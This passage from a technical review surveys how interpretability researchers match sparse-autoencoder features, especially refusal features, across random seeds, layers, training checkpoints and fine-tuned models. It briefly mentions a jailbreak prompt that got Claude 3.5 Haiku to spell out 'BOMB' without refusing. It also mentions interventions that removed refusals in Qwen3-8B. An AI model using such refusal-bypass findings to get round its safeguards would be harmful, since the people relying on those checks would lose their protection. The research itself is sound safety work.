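Cosine similarity can mislead even within a single training run. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that feature directions keep drifting after the features' meanings have settled, and stabilise only late in training. A strict cosine threshold would therefore make one drifting feature look like an old feature that disappeared and a new one that replaced it.

The best test of the third kind of sameness comes from image models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of an image encoder, differing only in their random start. Li removed one entry's contribution from the layer and recorded the change δ_A in the encoder's output, then did the same with the matched entry from the other dictionary to get δ_B. The error of the match is

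E = Σ ‖δ_B − δ_A‖² / Σ ‖δ_A‖²

summed over test images. Li accepted a match if E was at most 0.25, a standard that a change in the right direction and of half the right size would just meet.

Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the dictionary. In the worst setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their encoder and decoder directions had cosines above 0.7. To explain such failures, Li computed the same error at the layer itself, where it has a simple form:

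E_layer = 1 + r² − 2rck

Here c is the decoder cosine, k is the cosine between the two entries' lists of activations (like a correlation, but without subtracting the averages), and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two entries are equally strong (r = 1) and point almost the same way (c = 0.95), but fire on somewhat different image patches (k = 0.8). The error is then 2 − 1.52 = 0.48, a clear failure.

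This measure, which needs less computation, predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. However, one pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and it failed again on new images. The later layers had evidently amplified an initially small difference. These proportions have yet to be tested on language models.

For refusal, "the same effect" also depends on which intervention the researcher chooses. Du and colleagues tested the refusal direction of base Llama-3.1-8B in a version of the model that had been given only supervised fine-tuning. Adding the direction made this model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it left the refusal rate for harmful ones at 99%. The base model's direction therefore passes the addition test in the descendant but fails the removal test.

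### Matching two dictionaries

The entries of a dictionary come in arbitrary order, so entry 500 in one has no particular relation to entry 500 in another. The simplest method matches each entry to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several entries may then share a partner. One-to-one matching instead uses the pairing of all entries with the highest total similarity. Trying every pairing is impossible for large dictionaries, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one efficiently.

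In an invented example, a parent model has entries A1 to A3 and its child has B1 to B3. Each cell gives the decoder cosine followed by the activation correlation.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.72 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.90 |

The best one-to-one matching by cosine, which compares the features' directions, pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.40. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 instead gives 1.95. But this second matching is the best by correlation, which compares the features' firing, with a total of 2.50 against 1.25. With a threshold of 0.7, both measures imply that all three features passed from parent to child, but they match A1 and A2 to different child features. If A1 is the refusal feature, a researcher who uses cosine will follow B2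 from then on, and one who uses correlation will follow B1.

The example also shows a weakness of one-to-one matching. A1's nearest neighbour by cosine is B1, but the algorithm gives B1 to A2 only because A2 has no other good partner. This seems to be rare in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replaced nearest-neighbour matching with the Hungarian algorithm, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

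Cao, Do and Thai (2026) use a richer definition of similarity in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They describe each feature by the whole distribution of activations that express it, and measure how much work it would take to turn one feature's distribution into another's. They designed this for comparing layers, where decoder directions are hard to compare directly.

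Readers of this literature should also check what a score measures. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the abbreviation MCC for the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions:

MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(d_i, e_π(i))|

where π(i) is the partner of entry i. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), MCC is the average correlation between the activations of matched entries. The two papers use one name for two kinds of sameness.

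### How much of a dictionary recurs

Before interpreting a difference between parent and child, a researcher needs to know how much two dictionaries of the same model differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starts. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same entry in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In a 32,000-entry dictionary for the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even when nine dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the entries appeared in only one.

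Some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated this description as accurate. The entry paired with it in the second dictionary fired on fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A second run may therefore miss a feature even when its meaning is clear.

If a child model in a lineage were an exact copy of its parent and each had its own large dictionary, about 70% of the parent's features would still seem to have vanished, and these could easily include a refusal feature.

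Other studies report much better agreement, partly because they measure it differently. Song and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.80 on language-model activations, rather than the share of entries that pass a threshold. The choice of criterion had a large effect in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026). In dictionaries trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of entries had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some entry in another run, but fewer than 2% counted as shared under the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose.

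Training choices also affect the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. They also found more overlap in autoencoders that penalise the total size of the activations than in TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the autoencoder's weights and raised the strictly shared fraction on a small language model from under 2% to about 35% of the surviving entries. But the penalty eliminated around 90% of the dictionary, and they suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer entries.

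To study which features fail to recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 autoencoders that had a matching entry, defined as one with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, though the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule ignored the encoder. About 52% of entries recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The unstable entries mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as particular substrings, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions.

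The unstable entries changed from run to run, but they covered the same region of activation space. The main directions of one run's unstable entries described another run's unstable entries almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Similarly, two surveyors can choose different axes and still map the same flat surface. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 known features to one plane of a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

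If a refusal feature turned out to be unstable in this way, it would make more sense to trace the subspace that the unstable entries cover together than to trace any single entry. This would lose some detail, because a subspace can persist while the model changes how it uses the directions inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

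### Massive activations

The features that matter most to a model can be harder to find again than features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five of the ten language models they tested, on average 44 to 48 of the top 50 entries had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 expected for 50 random entries.

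The cause is the same huge coordinates that distorted Tsatsos's raw cosines. Transformers produce extremely large values in a few dimensions, mostly at particular token positions, and in the middle layers a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation in the activations. A TopK autoencoder has to reproduce this direction but is not penalised for large activations, so it can build it from many combinations of entries, and each run finds a different one. The entries partly cancel one another, so removing one disrupts this cancellation and damages the predictions, which makes the entry look important.

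Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 entries that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, ranking only the entries whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was below 0.01 worked nearly as well.

The problem also affects crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained jointly on two or more sets of activations, for instance from two checkpoints. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 and at the end of training. The correction raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in a second crosscoder from 2.7% to 93%. They got almost the same figures for a crosscoder trained on two identical copies of one checkpoint, so changes in the model did not cause the instability. Across the whole dictionary, 66% to 70% of the features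 recurred with or without the correction. The correction therefore makes the ranking trustworthy, but about a third of the features still depend on the random initialisation.

Selecting a feature because it responds to harmful requests, rather than because it ranks highly, may avoid the problem. A quick check of the feature's cosine similarity with the dominant direction would show whether the problem remains.

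### Feature splitting and gene duplication

A feature in one dictionary may correspond to several in another. This happens in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount the example of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, which was replaced by three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

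Feature splitting resembles gene duplication in biology. A copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene, and over generations one copy may take on a new function, or the two may divide the old one between them. Both descend from the same ancestral gene, so it would be a mistake to treat only one as its descendant and the other as new. One-to-one matching leads to the same mistake when a feature splits. If an ancestor had one entry for refusal, and a descendant had one for refusing requests about weapons and another for refusing medical questions, the algorithm would match the ancestral entry to one of them, and the other would appear to be new.

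Unlike gene duplication, which changes the organism, feature splitting can happen without any change in the model. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one tends to have narrower entries. Entries can also combine. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with three entries for colours and three for shapes, and a larger one with nine entries for combinations such as "blue square". The larger dictionary represents a coloured shape with one active entry instead of two, so training favours it, although it contains no new information. When they broke down the entries of a real dictionary, they found that the one for Einstein combined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

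Larger dictionaries also have entries for information that smaller ones miss. To tell these from refinements of existing entries, Leask and colleagues took each entry's highest cosine similarity with any entry in the smaller dictionary and counted the entry as new if that value fell below a threshold. They chose the thresholds by exploration, settling on 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2. An entry with a highest similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as new in GPT-2 but not in Gemma 2.

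An apparent split between parent and child is worth taking seriously only if both dictionaries have the same size and training recipe, and the split recurs with several random starts. Splitting doesn't explain most failed matches between equal-sized dictionaries, at least in Li's image models. When Li let a weighted combination of entries replace the single match, successes rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560 in the most favourable setting.

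### Fixing the rule in advance

A researcher who can choose among four definitions, three kinds of sameness and any threshold can find some version of "the refusal feature" that appears at almost any point in a model's history. Fixing the definition, the threshold and the null comparison before looking at that history prevents this.

Li's study set a good example by developing the test on one setting, fixing the bound of 0.25 and the main controls before measuring the three others, and labelling every later analysis as such. To trace refusal, one could tune the method on a family of models outside the tree and then apply it unchanged. The definition would have to specify the prompts, the layer, the token position and the kind of refusal it covers, since refusal may not be a single direction.

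The null comparison shows what score the method gives when there is nothing to find, which is usually not zero. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space have a cosine near zero, but the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones would have a cosine of about 0.14. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports dictionaries trained with limited computing power whose similarity scores were within 1.5% of those of random dictionaries, although their reconstruction error seemed to have converged. Li's shuffled matches, none of which passed in 4,608 attempts, are a suitable null for comparing effects, and Tsatsos's control directions are suitable for comparing angles.

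Tracing a lineage requires a second baseline to measure change, obtained by running the whole procedure twice on the parent with different random starts. If parent and child differ no more than the two runs do, there is no evidence that the feature changed between them. A model whose score falls between the two baselines should be marked "uncertain" on the tree, because forcing it into "present" or "absent" could record a gain or loss that never happened.

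Firing, direction and effect can be recorded on the tree as three separate characters, each with its own threshold. If a child model still detects harmful requests but no longer responds to its parent's refusal direction, the feature would count as "present" for one character and "absent" for another. Repeating the analysis with other thresholds is a useful check. If a small change in threshold moves the feature's apparent origin to a different model, the origin is not well established.

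## Tracing a feature back through the layers

With a rule for recognising a feature, a researcher can look for the layer that first computes it. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. If a feature is in the stream after layer 20, either it was there before that layer or the layer's attention block or MLP added it.

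### Matching one layer at a time

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, turned this into a procedure called backward matching. They start with the decoder direction f of an entry in the dictionary for the stream after a layer. They then find its highest cosine with any entry in three other dictionaries, which cover the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output:

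s_P = max over k of cos(f, d_k)

where the d_k are the decoder directions of the dictionary at point P. The scores suggest where the feature came from.

| Match in the stream before the layer | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Carried over and modified |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

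Features change too much between distant layers to be compared directly, so the method compares only neighbouring layers. Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a flow graph, which shows a feature's apparent sources back to the first layer. One published graph starts from a particle-physics feature at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B.

To test the links, Laptev and colleagues deleted a feature's best match and checked whether the feature switched off. It did so much more often than when they deleted a random choice from the five best matches. When a feature had active matches in several places, deleting one of them weakened the feature less. A feature may therefore have several sources within one layer, so looking for a single origin can be a mistake.

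Errors also build up along a chain. If 90% of the matches between neighbouring layers were right and the errors were independent, a chain of ten matches would be right only about 35% of the time. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) saw this drift in *Mechanistic Permutability* with SAE Match, an earlier method that pairs the features of two layers one to one. Chained pairings worked for nearby layers but diverged from direct pairings for more distant ones. Matched features stayed similar in meaning for about five layers. In the first ten layers, hardly any pairs had the same meaning, perhaps because the dictionaries there differed in how many entries were active at once.

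### How many features are new at each layer

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) suggests that features turn over much faster in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The study counted a feature as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature in the next layer. Some features persisted, including one for panic and anxiety that lasted through the first six layers. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% late in the network. Laptev and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Gemma 2 2B, where the later layers mostly carried features over.

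The two studies used different models and measures, and 0.95 is a strict threshold. Some of the turnover is matching error, which occurs even between two dictionaries of the same layer. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the vanished features were present in the part of the stream that the next dictionary failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of this. They suggest that the features had split or merged. For instance, one feature for Estonia seemed to require two features of the previous layer to be active together, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names.

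Similarity of direction is a poor way to find such combinations. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for them directly. They considered a feature s in the stream before a layer, a feature u in the MLP output and a feature t in the stream after the layer, and scored each triple by

I = (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / sd(t)

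where E is the average activation of t under the stated condition and sd is its standard deviation. In an invented example, t averages 0.1 overall, 0.2 when s is active, 0.3 when u is active and 2.0 when both are. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 3.2, so t depends on the combination.

Droste and colleagues then deleted u wherever s and u were both active, and called the effect strong if t changed by at least two standard deviations. Between two layers of Pythia-160M, 38,125 of the 262,735 triples showed a strong effect. In 88% of these, neither s nor u had a cosine of 0.7 or more with t. When u did have such a cosine with t, the effect was strong 70% of the time. A high cosine is therefore fairly good evidence of a link, but a low one does little to rule a link out. The cosine missed a smaller share of strong links in Gemma 3 4B (54%), though that test covered only the 30,000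 highest-ranked triples. A feature for harmful requests could easily be a combination of this kind, since it may depend on both a dangerous topic and a request for instructions.

Other recent methods avoid comparing directions from different layers. The optimal-transport method of Cao and colleagues takes the activations for both features from a single layer. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained dictionaries so that the features of one layer predict those of the next. The features of neighbouring layers then corresponded more closely in eight language models, but Kaneko and colleagues note that the training partly guarantees this, and they treat their deletion and steering experiments as the main independent evidence. Training dictionaries this way could also make a new feature look inherited from the previous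 layer.

### Copied forward or built again

Suppose a harm feature has nearly the same direction at layers 12 and 20. The residual stream may have carried it forward, because whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Or later layers may have computed it again from other information, such as an alarming word earlier in the request. The cosine similarity between the two directions would be high in both cases.

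Deleting the feature at layer 12 and looking for it at layer 20 helps to tell these apart. If it comes back, later layers can rebuild it. But they may not do so in a normal run, because networks can compensate for interference. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of pushing the activations towards happiness at one layer faded within a few layers and never reached the output, which the paper attributes to self-repair. The effect lasted when the push covered a range of layers.

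Serial homology is the relation between repeated structures in a single organism. *A Logical Model of Homology for Comparative Biology* gives vertebrae and the arms of a starfish as examples. According to *The pseudobranch of jawed vertebrates is a mandibular arch-derived gill*, serial homologues develop through a shared mechanism, whereas structures that are similar only because they converged develop through separate ones.

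The comparison between vertebrae and transformer layers is loose, because the same genes can build several vertebrae but each layer has its own weights. It doesn't apply to a feature that the residual stream merely carries forward, because that is the same feature persisting across layers. But it suggests that a researcher who finds similar features in two layers should check which components produce each one, and from what inputs.

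*Extent With Modification*, a study of beetle legs, found that changes in the legs often came with parallel changes in other appendages. Similarly, fine-tuning that alters the harm feature at layer 12 would probably alter it at layer 20 too, so counting these as two independent characters on a tree of models would exaggerate the evidence. Comparisons between models should use the same layer in each, which is easy for a parent and child with the same architecture but not for models of different depths. Zoologists have a similar problem when species differ in the number of repeated parts, as *A new morphological phylogeny of Malacostraca* notes for crustaceans.

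### Where a feature is readable, written and used

The standard causal check is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a source input and a target input, copies activations from the source run into the target run at one layer, and measures how far the result moves:

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Here p is the probability that a fixed readout assigns to the source's label. E is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect. Patching the whole stream shows whether the information at that layer affects the result, but not which component added it. To find that component, the researcher has to patch the output of a single MLP or attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block).

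*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) used patching to study how Llama-3.3-70B represents its user's expertise. A probe predicted the user's level most accurately at layer 8, with 79% accuracy among four levels. But patching at layer 8 had an effect of only 0.01, compared with 0.86 at layer 36. Probe accuracy had fallen to near chance by layer 40, so the final-layer probe used to measure these effects was probably weak. A check without a probe found a similar rise in effect over the same layers, though the whole study used only 28 synthetic conversations.

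The layer where a probe first succeeds depends on the probe. In one of the tasks in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small neural network probe could read the answer from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, but a linear readout could not until about layer 20. The best layer for reading a feature can also come before or after the best layer for changing behaviour. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, report that a probe read emotions best at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni, whereas steering worked best at layer 20. In MiniCPM-o, the order was reversed. Their headline 26-fold difference in effect compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as at layer 27, and its confidence interval just included zero.

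The entries that a probe relies on may also differ from those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe down into sparse-autoencoder entries. Deleting the entries closest to the probe's direction changed the model's answers only about a third as often as deleting entries chosen partly by how active they were. A failed steering experiment is not conclusive. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but patching had an effect at particular layers, and those layers differed between base and instruction-tuned models.

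*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives an example close to refusal. It uses Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, and pairs each prompt on a topic censored in China with a matched harmless control.

| Question about Qwen3-8B | Layer |
|---|---|
| Where does the signal for a sensitive topic form? | 15–16 |
| Which tested head does most to start the refusal signal? | 17 |
| Which head has the most effect when its share of the topic signal is weakened? | 22 |

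Frank identified the head at layer 17 by swapping its activations between the two prompts of a pair. Disabling it also weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested, including the one at layer 22. The layer 17 head ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would have missed it. The top-ranked head was at layer 35.

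Swapping the layer-17 head's activations closed only about 1% of the gap between the prompts in one direction and 0.3% in the other, and Frank ran this test on just ten heads. The gap is based on how probable the model finds the harmless prompt's answer, not on how often it refuses. In a test with human raters on another model, Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding head left 32 of 33 refusals in place, whereas disabling ten heads across several layers left 8. In Qwen3-8B, a strong enough change to the whole stream at the detection layer reduced refusals of prompts about Tiananmen from 100% to 0%. The layer where changing the feature alters behaviour therefore depends on how much of the network the researcher changes.

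### Anthropic's account of the harmful-request feature

Attribution graphs follow many features at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them on their employer Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with a dictionary of 30 million features that approximates them, and calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones and to the next token. The graph describes this replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original and needs testing by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) extends the technique by starting the graph from a probe, to find which features produce what the probe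 detects.

When someone asks Claude how to make a bomb, features for bombs and for making things activate features for dangerous weapon requests. These, together with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, activate general features for harmful requests and refusals. An experiment gives some causal evidence that the specific features activate the general ones. In a jailbreak prompt that got the model to spell out "BOMB" without refusing, artificially activating a "make a bomb" feature on that word activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately.

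To explain how this mechanism arose, Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines these into general harmful-request features that trigger refusal. They describe their evidence, with appropriate caution, as "suggestive of the hypothesis". Features for specific harms mostly fire on text of the kind used in pretraining, and they feed the general features, which typically fire in conversations with an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data also had very few refusal features.

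A dictionary could lack refusal entries even if the network had the mechanism, because it has entries for what occurs often in its own training text, and ordinary web text contains few assistants refusing requests. The other two observations describe what the features do now, and a feature that fires on web text today may have changed during fine-tuning. Gradient descent also adjusts all the layers together, so a feature at layer 10 may be more recent than one at layer 20. The specific features are therefore not necessarily older just because they come earlier in the computation.

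Other histories could produce the same graph. The base model might already have had a general feature for harmful requests, learned from arguments and refusals between people online, and fine-tuning might only have tied it to the assistant's role. Or fine-tuning might have strengthened a weak connection that already existed. This last possibility has some support in open models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of neurons in base models that could produce refusals.

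### What one finished model can show about its past

A finished model shows how its parts depend on one another now, but there may be more than one valid account of those dependencies. When Yu and colleagues searched one checkpoint several times for a set of neurons sufficient for refusal, the sets overlapped by only 26% on average. A researcher who found one set in a base model and another in its assistant might therefore conclude that training had replaced the mechanism, even though both sets could have been in both models. Yu and colleagues also followed one set through fine-tuning by starting each search from the previous checkpoint's result. Sets from consecutive checkpoints then overlapped by 78% to 98%, but starting from the previous result makes a high overlap more likely.

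With the base model as well, researchers can test what training changed. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. On harmful requests, transplanting the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as transplanting the attention weights. This can be consistent with Frank's finding that an attention head helps to start the refusal signal. The head may have existed in the base model and needed little change, while fine-tuning mostly altered the MLPs around it. This explanation is only a possibility, because the two studies did not examine the same mechanism in the same model. The effects of the transplants did not simply add up, since adding some aligned MLP blocks reduced refusal.

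Comparing a base model with its later checkpoints could test the hypothesis of Lindsey and colleagues. If they are right, the base model should have features for bombs and hacking but no general harmful-request feature that they activate. During fine-tuning, the connections from the specific features to the general one should strengthen, while the specific features stay roughly the same. Outsiders can't check this in Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights, but they could in an open model with published checkpoints. If the base model already had the general feature, connected to the specific ones, fine-tuning could not have assembled it in that model.

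## Dating a feature's appearance during training

A researcher can look for a feature directly in saved checkpoints, but only in the few model families whose developers publish them. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* lists 154 checkpoints for the Pythia models and roughly 1,450 for the first OLMo family, but none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Most of the evidence on when features form therefore comes from the Pythia base models.

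### One dictionary per checkpoint or one for all

One procedure is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and then match entries across the resulting dictionaries. Each dictionary can then fit its own checkpoint as well as possible, but the matching is fragile, since even two dictionaries of the same checkpoint can differ in a large share of their entries. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* reduces this problem by starting each dictionary from the previous checkpoint's dictionary. Each entry then keeps its number, and the later dictionaries need less than a twentieth of the training steps. But an entry's meaning may still change during training. In Pythia-410M, some entries switched from one word or concept to another.

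The other procedure is to train one crosscoder on all the checkpoints together. For a token x, it reads the activations a_c(x) of every checkpoint c and combines them into a single list of feature activities:

f(x) = σ( Σ E_c a_c(x) + b )

The sum runs over the checkpoints, E_c is a matrix of encoder weights, b is a constant, and σ sets weak activities to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations:

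â_c(x) = Σ f_i(x) d_i,c + b_c

This sum runs over the features, and d_i,c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. By construction, a feature has the same activity at every checkpoint, but its direction can rotate and change in length (norm). Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features. If a feature does not improve reconstruction at a checkpoint, the norm of its direction there should shrink towards zero.

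For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

R = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

R is the later checkpoint's share of the feature's total norm across the two checkpoints. It is near 0 for a feature that only the earlier checkpoint has, near 1 for one that only the later checkpoint has, and 0.5 for one equally strong in both. If the norm is 0.2 in the earlier checkpoint and 1.8 in the later one, R is 0.9, which suggests that the feature arose between them. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this to any number of models by taking each model's share of the total, so a feature used equally by M models scores 1/M in each. Another common formula divides the difference between the norms by the larger one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. It gives 0.94 in the same example, so a cut-off from one paper may not suit another.

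### How crosscoders misdate features

A feature may be present even when its norm is near zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that the standard crosscoder often made features already in the base model look new. The cause is the crosscoder's L1 penalty, which increases with each feature's activity multiplied by the norms of its directions.

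A crosscoder can make a feature wrongly appear exclusive to the chat model in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the feature is present but weaker in the base model, and the penalty shrinks its base-model vector to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept with one entry in the chat model and other entries in the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of entries, one apparently exclusive to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

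They also devised a check called latent scaling. It takes the feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − a_base(x)‖²

over many tokens. Doing the same for the chat model gives a second multiplier, and the ratio of the base multiplier to the chat one is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. To tell the two faults apart, Minder and colleagues repeated the fit on the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage leaves its trace, and on the part it had reconstructed, where decoupling does.

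Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model failed this check. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations per batch instead of penalising norms, largely avoided both faults. Minder and colleagues then added its most chat-specific features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half of these features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply, while the other half closed 6%.

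Some of the chat-specific features respond to harmful requests, but chat training may not have created them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started firing on different inputs. For example, a base model's feature might fire on online arguments about weapons, and fine-tuning might make it fire on requests to an assistant. A crosscoder has only one list of activities for both models, so it can't record this as a change in one feature.

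Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and treat different features as shared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), many features counted as shared because their norms were similar in both models, although their directions had cosines near zero or even −1. A low cosine is weaker evidence of a difference here than it would be within one training run, because the two networks have different designs. To counter the bias towards shared features, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves 10% of the dictionary for features with identical directions in both models and lets them fire more often. This leaves the other entries freer to represent what is specific to one model.

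### Features that last from early training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries for seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, covering four layers of each model. The checkpoints were at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). They paired the entries of neighbouring checkpoints one to one and counted a pair as the same feature if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. They called a feature a persistent carrier if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

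At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of 51 carriers (73%) were already present in Pythia-160M and 29 of 49 (59%) in Pythia-410M. Pythia-160M still predicted text poorly at that point, with a loss above 5 nats (the unit of prediction error), compared with about 2.9 at the end. Roughly a third of the carriers were weakly active even at step 0, when the weights were random.

The definition of a carrier biases the dates towards early training. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can appear at only three checkpoints, too few to qualify. Stecher and colleagues note that the share present by step 1,000 rises to 100% if a carrier must appear at all six checkpoints, but this is true by definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six. The percentages therefore apply only to long-lasting features.

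To measure how much the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once, across layers, and recorded the rise in loss. They did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size. Features in the first group contained about as many other features' firing patterns as the carriers did, but had shorter lineages. Features in the second group fired about as often as the carriers but contained no other feature's pattern. The table gives the rise in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

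| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similar features with shorter lineages | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features containing no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the carriers did the most damage in both models, but the evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker in Pythia-160M, where the intervals of the first two groups overlap. Removing that model's 19 hardest-to-interpret carriers, many of which respond to corrupted characters and fragments of text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the 32 with clearer meanings raised it by 0.001. A refusal feature would presumably resemble the carriers with clearer meanings, so these results give little reason to think that it would matter more if it had formed early.

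Pythia-160M had no carriers in layer 11, the last layer. The number of active entries in that layer's dictionary fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model kept improving. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. Training the dictionary on ten times as much data only raised the number of active entries at the final checkpoint from 37 to 38. The dictionary is too poor to show whether the features disappeared or the method stopped detecting them.

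### Firing patterns settle before directions

At step 1,000, the carriers already fired in much the same pattern as at the end of training, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Stecher and colleagues tested how much this change mattered by putting the directions from step 1,000 into the final dictionary. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the carriers. Restoring the old encoder weights, which determine when an entry fires, raised the loss by less (0.58 and 0.44 nats).

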